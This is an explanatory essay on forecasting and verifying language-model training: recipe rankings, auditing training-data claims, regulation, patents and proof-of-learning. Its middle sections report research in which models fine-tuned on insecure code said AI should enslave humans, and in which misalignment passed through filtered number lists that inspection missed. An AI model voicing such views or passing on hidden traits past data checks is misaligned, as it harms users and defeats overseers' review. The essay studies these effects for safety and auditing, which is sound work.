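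The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked which recipe gave the better average score on ten multiple-choice tests at 1 billion parameters, and whether the same recipe also scored better in smaller models. At 150 million parameters, the better recipe was the same for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grows with the square of model size. A 150-million-parameter model therefore takes only about 2% as much compute to train as a 1-billion-parameter model.

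Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small models. None gave better decisions for the same amount of computing than ranking the recipes at one small size. A scaling law can identify a recipe that starts behind and overtakes later, but it has more constants to estimate, and noise in the small runs affects all of them. The researchers saw such crossovers often, so a better method could still beat the simple ranking.

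Measuring the probability that the small models gave to the right answer, instead of their accuracy, helped more. A model gets a question right only when it gives the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one, but that probability can start rising long before then. With this measure, the researchers predicted the winner more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two programming tests, using 0.01% of the large model's computing, or about as much as it takes to train a model with 10 million parameters. On two mathematics tests, the forecasts stayed close to guessing.

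A success rate of 80% means that about 60 of the 300 pairs were predicted wrongly. Many of these pairs presumably have nearly equal scores, so the wrong choice makes little difference. The correct answers are also somewhat uncertain, because they come from three runs per recipe, and scores at the largest size could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points between runs. The test covers only models of up to 1 billion parameters, with one ratio of tokens to parameters, and commercial models are far larger. The researchers could see whether a rejected recipe would have done better because they trained all 25 at the largest size, but a developer who trains only the chosen recipe at full size can't.

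*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts benchmark scores for a new mixture of sources, which comparing finished recipes can't do. It first predicts the model's losses from the mixture, then predicts the scores from those losses. The second step needs losses on more than 200 separate sets of text, which suggests that a single average loss leaves out much of what determines a score.

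### Insecure code and harmful advice

A developer can write a benchmark before training and measure progress on it, but unwanted behaviour is harder to predict because nobody may have thought to test for it. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment in which training a model on a narrow task changed its answers to unrelated questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and several new ones.

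Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. They also asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or illegal advice. Another language model rated 20% of the answers as misaligned, meaning roughly that they were harmful, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

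Three control experiments narrowed down the cause of the broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce it. Neither did fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests, so the misalignment isn't simply a failure of refusal training. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. The third control used the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it, for example for a security class, and this didn't produce broad misalignment either.

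The last control matters most for predicting a model's behaviour from its recipe. "6,000 examples of insecure code" describes the training data of both the model that praised slavery and the one that didn't. The two datasets differed in how the requests were worded, which few people would have thought important enough to report. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as from their content.

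They also found that the effect depends heavily on the starting model. It was nearly absent in weaker models, but about 50% of answers were misaligned after they fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The effect also appeared in a pretrained Qwen model with no post-training, so a company's safety training can't be the sole cause. Changing the question format to ask for the answer inside a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in some models that had seemed unaffected by ordinary questions.

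Other groups have since reproduced the main finding. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found more misalignment on all six benchmarks, including a rise of 23.1 percentage points on deception. It also covers models from four open families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models that were better aligned before fine-tuning tended to deteriorate more (correlation −0.60). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in two GPT and two Qwen models. Alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code.

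Emergent misalignment doesn't appear every time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier study in which insecure code didn't cause it in Qwen3-32B, while Betley and colleagues cite work in which subtly harmful advice did cause it in that model. Researchers who fine-tuned chatbots on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Anyone who now fine-tunes a chatbot on bad medical advice should therefore expect some misalignment on other subjects, but the rate for a new combination of model and dataset still has to be measured by experiment.

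Better forecasts may require looking inside the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before narrow fine-tuning. From these recordings, they could predict which questions would get worse answers afterwards. This method requires the starting weights as well as the recipe.

### Traits passed on through numbers

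Someone reading the training examples in emergent misalignment could at least have seen that something was wrong with them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found a case where reading the data wouldn't help. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the lists, without the instruction about owls.

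The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the instruction, or from one told to love a different animal, had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, and call the two models the teacher and the student.

The same method can pass on harmful behaviour. The researchers made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and they removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Almost 10% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. In a more realistic test, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless. The student trained on these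 solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

They also proved that some transfer should occur whenever the teacher and student start from the same weights. The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose that the teacher takes a small training step Δ_T that makes it like owls more. On any set of inputs, its outputs change by about JΔ_T, where J is the table of how much each output changes with each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one step toward those new outputs moves its own weights by

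Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two steps is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. It therefore comes to like owls slightly more too, except in the unlikely case where the overlap is exactly zero. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. The proof covers only one very small step and doesn't say how strong the effect will be. It can't explain why a fine-tuned student goes from 12% to 60%, for instance.

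The experimental results are mostly consistent with the requirement of a common origin. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their initial weights, but not reliably between other pairs of different models. In an experiment with small networks, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits by copying a few of its teacher's outputs, unrelated to digits, on random images. This worked only if the two shared their initial weights or the student had first learned to behave like the teacher's initial network. Differences in architecture mattered much less. An architecture description is therefore a poor guide to which models can pass traits to each other, and a record of each model's ancestry would be more useful.

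Later work suggests that, with enough data, the effect can also occur weakly between models without a common origin. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on one million number sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, so a common origin clearly makes the effect much stronger.

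*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) independently confirmed the basic finding in Qwen2.5-7B, though some of the numbers differed. Nobody can yet predict which traits will pass from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues found that this Qwen model passes on a liking for cats and eagles but not for kangaroos or leopards, and they don't know why. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and students trained on the paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often. The increase for owls was 3.6 points, which could have been chance.

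How a developer fine-tunes the student may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network instead of all its weights. The proof by Cloud and colleagues doesn't assume LoRA, so the effect can occur to some degree without it, but LoRA might be what makes the effect large enough to notice in a language model. Outsiders can't check this for the original GPT experiments, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

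The hidden signal can sometimes be detected. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes a test that uses the probabilities a pretrained model gives to the sequences. Given 30 sequences at a time, the test separated an owl-loving teacher's numbers from a train-loving teacher's with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking two language models to classify the sequences gave scores of 0.61 and 0.68. But the test's score fell to 0.70 when one of the teachers had no special instruction, which is closer to the problem a developer would face. The developer would also have to know which trait to look for.

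### Understanding a network through its recipe

These surprises bear on an older argument about what it means to understand a neural network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that, at least for now, people understand networks best through their architecture, objective and learning rule. The argument has four premises:

1. A few pages of code are enough to state a network's architecture, objective and learning rule, and people who study that code understand it.
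2. People can't meaningfully understand a system without a compact description of it.
3. A network that does a complicated task well has no compact description, because most of what it has learned comes from a complicated world.
4. The recipe lets people change the system and build new ones for other tasks, while the finished weights are useful for little beyond the task they already do.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the third premise with games. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. An image classifier has to contain facts about balloons, for example, and these don't follow from any general principle. Lillicrap and Kording are mainly interested in the brain, and they conclude that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains develop and learn.

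The obvious objection is that knowing how something was made doesn't tell you what it computes. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discusses what it would take to understand artificial networks even when their connections, learning rule and entire training history are known. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, for example, in which a network can spend a long time apparently just memorising its training examples and then suddenly start to answer new ones correctly. The architecture, objective and learning rule stay the same throughout, but the network does something quite different after the change.

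Lillicrap and Kording could accept all of this, because their claim is a comparison. They don't claim that the recipe reveals how a network tells a cat from a dog, and they say that nobody can explain this from the weights either. They also allow that someone may eventually find a good way to describe trained networks. They are right about engineering too, since developers make predictions about recipes, such as scaling laws and DataDecide's rankings, without knowing what any particular weight does.

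The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a person with one question about a network doesn't need a description of the whole. Betley and colleagues describe later studies that found a direction in a model's internal activity associated with misaligned answers, and others that greatly reduced the misalignment by suppressing such activity. The researchers didn't have to explain everything the model knew. These results also count against the fourth premise, since the researchers changed a model's behaviour by studying the finished network. Experiments with the recipe have helped too. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, the misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

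Emergent misalignment also exposes a problem with leaving the data out of a compact recipe, as Lillicrap and Kording do. They treat the data separately, because nobody can take in millions of examples, and expect understanding to come from the architecture, objective and learning rule. But the model that became misaligned could share all three with the one trained on requested insecure code. The two models differed in the wording of the users' messages in their training data.

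## What an auditor can conclude from documentation

When a company describes how it trained a model, it makes claims that outsiders have to decide whether to believe. Suppose a company publicly states that it used no medical records to train its chatbot. An auditor might have the company's documents, permission to send questions to the model, the weights, or the training data and code.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the model, while white-box access includes full access to the weights. Grey-box access is in between, such as when the auditor can also see the probability the model gives each token. Outside-the-box access covers everything about how the company built and deployed the model. A two-page summary and the entire training set both fall in this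 last category, but they are very different evidence, so it helps to treat documents separately from data and code.

### Documents

Model cards and datasheets are especially well-known documentation formats. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short statements of a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, answer a standard list of questions about a dataset, such as who collected it and why. One question is whether the dataset contains confidential material, with doctor-patient confidentiality as an example, so a completed datasheet would address the medical-records claim directly.

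Suppose a company claims that it trained a model without patient notes. An auditor with only documents can refute the claim if the company's own papers contradict it, for example if a contract shows that the company bought patient notes from a hospital for training. But the auditor can't confirm the claim this way. Agreement among the documents shows only that the company is consistent, and the people who wrote them may be honestly mistaken, since nobody has read everything in a large web crawl.

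Documents are better evidence about a company's procedures, such as whether it had a written policy on health data before training began. They also help an auditor choose what to test. For instance, if a document mentions training on users' conversations, the auditor can ask whether patients pasted their medical test results into the chatbot.

### Queries

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit because they give evidence about the system itself. An auditor could give the chatbot the opening lines of a real patient record and ask it to continue. If the continuation matched the rest of the record, and the text had never been public, the company's claim would almost certainly be false. A realistic record that matched no real patient would not disprove the claim, because a model can learn the style from textbooks. The auditor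 therefore needs real records for comparison and a hospital's permission to use them.

Failing to find a patient record in a chatbot's output is much weaker evidence about its training data than finding one. Language models can reproduce only some of the text they trained on, and a company can add a filter that blocks anything resembling a patient record. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no records, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such prompts would produce one. But that limit applies only to the chatbot's output, and a model trained on a million records could still meet it.

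Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions. This is less of a problem for claims about ordinary behaviour, because an auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot gives a wrong dose can ask it several thousand questions and estimate the rate.

### Weights

An auditor who has the weights can bypass any filters around the model and use gradients to search for revealing prompts, which is usually more efficient than guessing. Fine-tuning can also recover knowledge that the company trained the model not to reveal. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety measures. These methods could uncover, for example, a medical record that ordinary queries would miss.

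The auditor can also measure the probability the model gives to each word of a real record and compare these probabilities with those for similar records written after training ended. Unusually high probabilities suggest that the record was in the training data, although its phrases may just be more predictable.

Weights can sometimes provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to that claim. It is hard to think of a similar test for whether a model was trained on medical records, because a model trained only on textbooks would also represent diagnoses and drug doses. Finding those concepts would therefore be almost no evidence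 that the training data included records.

### Training data and code

Even full access to a model's weights doesn't let an auditor evaluate the training data, according to Casper and colleagues' list of the methods each kind of access allows. An auditor who has the data can search it for hospital names, patient numbers and the standard headings of clinical notes. One real record is enough to refute a claim that the data contains no patient records. The developer may not know that such records are there. Casper and colleagues cite two studies that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training sets.

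How much an auditor can conclude from finding no records depends on the search method. If the auditor reads a random sample of 10,000 documents from a billion and finds none, the 95% upper limit on the share of records in the dataset is about 0.03%, which still allows for 300,000 of them. A computer search for typical headings covers the whole dataset but might miss scanned letters or notes in another language. The auditor can also check the code to see which files the training program loads and which it filters out.

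The auditor and the company also have to agree on what "training" includes. The company may have fine-tuned the chatbot on users' conversations, or on answers from another company's model that was trained on medical records. Even a perfect search can show only that the files the company handed over contain no medical records. The auditor needs separate technical proof that those files produced the weights.

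| Access | What would refute the claim | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | a contract or datasheet that mentions patient records | the company's account is consistent |
| Queries | the chatbot recites a real, unpublished record | such recitations are rare for the prompts tried |
| Weights | a record recovered with gradients or fine-tuning | stronger methods found no memorised record |
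| Data and code | a record in the files used for training | the search found none in the files supplied |

Two audits that both "found no evidence" can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how likely each was to expose a false claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor initially sees a 20% chance that the company used medical records. If queries would expose this use 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 15%. If a search of the data would expose it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%.

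### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit can't easily judge how much the auditor saw and how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies with the most capable models. The levels differ in both respects.

| Level | Access relevant to training claims | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
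|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | queries, and the company's statements about training | undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | samples of training logs, part of the data, staff interviews | problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | all weights and training data, with continuous monitoring | collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | several million dollars a year |
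| 4 | tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level feasible when they wrote. They expected the second to be feasible by mid-2026, and the others possibly during 2027 if significant investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from more demand for audits, but this doesn't weaken their account of what each level would miss.

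A level 1 auditor would mostly repeat the company's assurance on the medical-records claim. The same audit could provide useful evidence on whether the chatbot helps with cyberattacks, because the auditor can test that with queries. At level 2, the auditor could search part of the data for medical records but would have to assume that the rest was similar. Only level 3 includes all the data. An audit report therefore needs to state the evidence for each conclusion, since one overall level can hide large differences in how well the conclusions are supported.

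Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one model can be misleading about the company. Companies keep many checkpoints and customised versions. A search of the data behind the public chatbot, for example, doesn't cover a version that the company fine-tuned for a chain of hospitals.

### What European regulators can ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing, and its *Annex XI* (2024) sets out the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Developers must give a general description of the model that includes "the architecture and number of parameters". They must also describe the training methods and the key design choices, with the reasons for them. For the data, they must state its type and origin and how they selected and cleaned it.

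In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they meet these duties. Its transparency chapter, reproduced on an Italian banking-law site as the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), commits signatories to keeping this documentation. The accompanying form has separate entries for data from web crawling, private datasets, users and synthetic sources. The architecture entry is for a general description, and its example, "a transformer architecture", is even less specific than the one-line description of GPT-2.

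Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers supply these documents on request to the Commission's AI Office and to national authorities. Companies that build products on a model receive a smaller set of information, listed in Annex XII, and trade secrets remain protected. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models must publish this summary too, but are exempt from the other two duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

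The duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, ask for access to a model or its source code, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are two months old, so it is too early to judge how often the Commission will inspect models or source code as well as documents.

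A regulator relying on the form can conclude little more about medical records than anyone else relying on documents. But a company can be fined for giving the Commission misleading information, so it has a reason to check its data before answering. That makes its statement on the form somewhat better evidence than the same sentence in a blog post.

### Approving retraining in advance

Makers of medical software often want to retrain it as new data arrive, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan and ask the FDA to approve them in advance.

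The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices divides a predetermined change control plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the collection of new data, the retraining procedure, the tests a new version must pass, and how updates reach users.

After each retraining, the manufacturer runs those tests and compares the results with the plan's thresholds. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another FDA review, and it records the change in its quality system. If the version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The FDA has approved the recipe and the tests, and the manufacturer checks each new set of weights.

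Testing every version makes sense because runs of the same recipe can behave differently, but it relies heavily on the test. Suppose a plan requires the software to detect at least 90% of 500 confirmed cases of a disease, and a retrained version would detect only 88% in the long run. That version would still pass about one time in ten. If the manufacturer tested ten such versions, each on different patients, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly two in three. A plan can reduce this risk by requiring a larger margin. An average can also hide failures on particular kinds of patient, as it hid the differences between the 100 copies of BERT.

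### A patent application without training data

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires a description clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0161/18* (2020) applies this rule to a neural network. (EPO stands for the European Patent Office.)

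ARC Seibersdorf Research applied for a patent on a method of measuring how much blood the heart pumps. A device would record blood pressure away from the heart, a neural network would convert the recording into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, and a further calculation would give the heart's output. The application's only guidance on training was that the data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, body types and states of health, so that the network didn't become too specialised.

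The board ruled that this was not enough. The application didn't identify suitable input data or describe even one suitable dataset, so a skilled reader couldn't reproduce the training and couldn't carry out the invention without it.

The missing details also undermined the applicant's argument that the method was inventive. The applicant said the network gave precise results by taking into account how the pressure wave changes on its way from the aorta. The board saw no reason to believe this without details of the training. The patent claim specified only that learning determines the network's weights, which is true of any neural network. The method therefore differed from a known one only in using a neural network for the conversion, which a 2001 paper had already done.

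The decision shouldn't be read as requiring every applicant to publish its training set. The patent examiners had refused the application only for lacking an inventive step. The board raised the disclosure problem itself, and the applicant never answered it. Managing IP's *Shedding light on the black box* draws on six of the boards' decisions and concludes that applicants don't have to specify every detail of the model, the training data and the other settings.

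The EPO's current examination guidelines also focus on whether a reader can obtain the promised result. Under wording added in March 2024, a description may be insufficient if it has too little detail about the mathematical methods and training datasets to reproduce the technical effect across everything claimed, which would make it "more like an invitation to a research programme" (Todd and Hall, 2024, *Updated EPO Guidelines on AI*). The 2026 edition, which was due to take effect on 1 April, explains the point further, according to Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*.

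Patent law therefore sets a standard close to independent reproduction, in which any weights will do as long as the network achieves the effect. An application could easily meet this standard by describing one suitable public dataset, even if the company trained its own product on other data. An auditor checking the medical-records claim needs to know what data one particular network was trained on, which a patent doesn't establish.

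### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, used 100 yes-or-no questions to score 13 companies on how much they tell the public about their main models. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The companies disclosed least about their training data. Five questions covered its size, its languages, its subject areas, outside access to it, and whether the description would let someone replicate it. Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, earned no points on these questions, and only IBM earned all five. Six companies, again including OpenAI and Google, didn't disclose the basic facts about the model, such as size and architecture. Many of them publish model cards or technical reports, so Wan and colleagues conclude that these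 documents generally lack essential information.

The average score had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the fall in 2025 partly reflects harder questions. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. Companies also appear to be disclosing less. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. For companies that didn't submit one, the researchers searched for public information and may have missed some.

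A high score also doesn't mean that a company's statements are true. The Index awards points for publishing an answer, and its researchers can't check the answer because they don't have access to the training data.

### What "open source" requires

The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, is stricter than most companies' practice. It requires the weights and code to be released under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them, along with enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

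That information has three parts. The developer must describe all the training data, including any it can't share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. It must list the public data and where to find them. It must also list the data that others can get from third parties, even if they have to pay.

Under the Open Source AI Definition, a model trained on confidential hospital records can count as open source if its developer describes the records. This allows open development in medicine, where publishing the data would often be illegal. But outsiders can't check the description without seeing the records, so if the developer claims to have removed patients' names, users have to trust that claim. The definition also doesn't specify how similar two systems must be to qualify as "substantially equivalent". A rebuilt system could match the original on benchmarks and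 still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

### Why companies keep their training secret

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, architecture, data and training method. The competitive argument is serious because a good data recipe can be expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Wan and colleagues answer that current conditions don't force companies to be secretive, because IBM received every available point for disclosing the data, computing and methods behind its model. But IBM estimates that this model cost about $10 million in total. A company that spends far more, and competes mainly on having the best model, may have more to lose from disclosure.

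There is better evidence that security worries are sometimes overstated. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, including Google and Anthropic, which cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. But Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and they agree that some details should stay confidential.

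Their solution is to show those details to auditors and publish only the conclusions. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this safely. An auditor could run tests through an interface that never reveals the weights, or examine the weights on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites on similar terms. Auditors seem to pose no more risk than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to recruit. The technical methods are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both the model and the auditor's questions, but only on small models that weren't in public use.

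Confidential access also resolves most of the privacy objection. A training set with no medical records can still contain other personal information, so a company can't simply publish it to prove that the medical records are absent. An auditor could search the data on the company's own machines and report only whether the search found any medical records.

Secrecy also protects companies from lawsuits. Wan and colleagues think copyright cases, such as the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, discourage companies from describing their data. A confidential audit offers less protection against lawsuits than against competitors, because a court might order the company to hand over the findings. Companies may therefore resist giving an auditor access to their data even when the auditor can guarantee that no competitor will see it.

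Some companies also argue that auditors don't need access to a system's internals. While lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for performance, because the code that trains a network doesn't specify what the network will do. But an auditor can't confirm from inputs and outputs alone that a company kept medical records out of its training data.

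## Checking that a model came from its declared training

An auditor who searches a company's training files and finds no medical records still has to establish that those files produced the deployed weights. Repeating the training run would cost as much as the original, and even a faithful repeat could produce different weights, as happened when Chang and colleagues reran pretraining with the original seed. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that a developer can collect during training and an outsider can check at much lower cost.

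### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a detailed record of each training run, mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have the final weights, but only the developer who trained the model should have a record of how training produced them.

During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings and examples used at each step. The developer also computes a hash of those examples, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, then encrypts and signs the record and can publish it with a timestamp. The data can stay private until a verifier asks for them, and the hashes prevent the developer from inventing suitable data at that point.

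The verifier works through four steps:

1. Test whether the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights. If the developer started from a pretrained model, that model needs its own proof.
2. Choose some of the segments between neighbouring checkpoints.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and repeat its k steps with the recorded data and settings.
4. Compare the resulting weights W′ with the developer's next checkpoint W, and accept the segment if ‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ, where δ is a tolerance.

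The first test is sensitive. In an experiment with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the weights stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps, when the network was still barely better than guessing.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which gives 1,000 segments. Checking ten of them takes 1,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Storage is a larger burden. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB per checkpoint at 16 bits each, so 1,000 checkpoints take 140 TB. Repeating a segment trained with Adam also requires the optimizer's two running averages for each weight, and storing them at the same precision would triple the total.

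Checking ten segments will probably expose widespread cheating but miss cheating confined to a few segments. If 100 of the 1,000 segments were false, ten chosen at random would include at least one false segment about 65% of the time. If only ten were false, the chance would fall to about 10%, and the verifier would have to check about 260 segments, or 26% of the run, to raise it to 95%.

Jia and colleagues check the segments in which the weights moved furthest, because a false training record tends to contain an unusually large jump. They tested this on a false record with one such jump. Checking the largest change in each pass over the data found the jump, whereas the same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

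### Why the comparison needs a tolerance

The verifier's W′ will rarely equal W exactly, because different processors and software add numbers in different orders. Jia and colleagues measured the resulting error by repeating the training of ResNet-20 from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order. They divided each error by the distance between two independently trained models, so an error of 1 means the repeat is as far from the original model as an independently trained one would be.

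| What they repeated | Error |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, starting from the recorded weights | 0.001 |
| The whole run of 78,000 steps | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic operations | 0.569 |

An honest repeat of the whole run would therefore have looked almost like a different model. Checking the run in segments avoids this because each segment starts from a recorded checkpoint, so errors have little time to grow. Even with checkpoints only every 390 steps, the error stayed below that of the deterministic repeat.

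The tolerance has to be larger than any error an honest developer would produce, so that a verifier with different chips doesn't reject that developer's records, but much smaller than 1, so that the verifier doesn't accept records that leave something out. With any tolerance, the verifier will miss changes that move the weights less than rounding does, such as a few extra documents in a large batch. Since every segment gets its own allowance, departures that are each too small to detect could add up over a long run.

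Exact determinism would remove the need for a tolerance. DeepSeek reports that training for its V4 models is bit-for-bit reproducible, so a verifier with the same chips and software could demand an exact match and compare hashes instead of full sets of weights. But in 2021, PyTorch's deterministic operations didn't reduce the reproduction error for ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues report that using these operations also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

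### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed checks to catch a company that hides its training data from a regulator. This is harder than catching a thief who forges a training record to avoid the cost of training, because the company has already trained the model, can work from the real record, and may be willing to spend even more on a convincing false one. They note that other researchers have shown weaknesses in the original proof-of-learning scheme, including forged records that pass its checks.

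In their scheme, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints. The developer can't choose the seed freely, because it has to compute the seed from the data before training:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can train more than once on the same data. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order. If a company trained on patient notes and later declared a dataset without them, the declared data would imply an order the real run didn't follow.

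To find out which order the run did follow, Choi and colleagues use a side effect of training. A model briefly does better on text it has just seen than on similar text it hasn't. They measure this for a text d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.15 between two checkpoints, while the loss on the text used between them falls from 3.20 to 3.11. M for that text then rises from 0 to 0.04. M for text used elsewhere in the run should not jump like this at that point.

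The researchers trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, M was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the text. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, and it was clearer in larger models over the range from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

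The same measurement limits how much declared data a developer could have skipped. Take the rise in M for each held-out text and find the value that 10% of them fall below. Few texts that the model trained on should fall below it. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped a share κ of a segment, at least 0.1κ of the segment's texts should fall below the value:

κ ≤ (share of the segment's texts below the value) / 0.1

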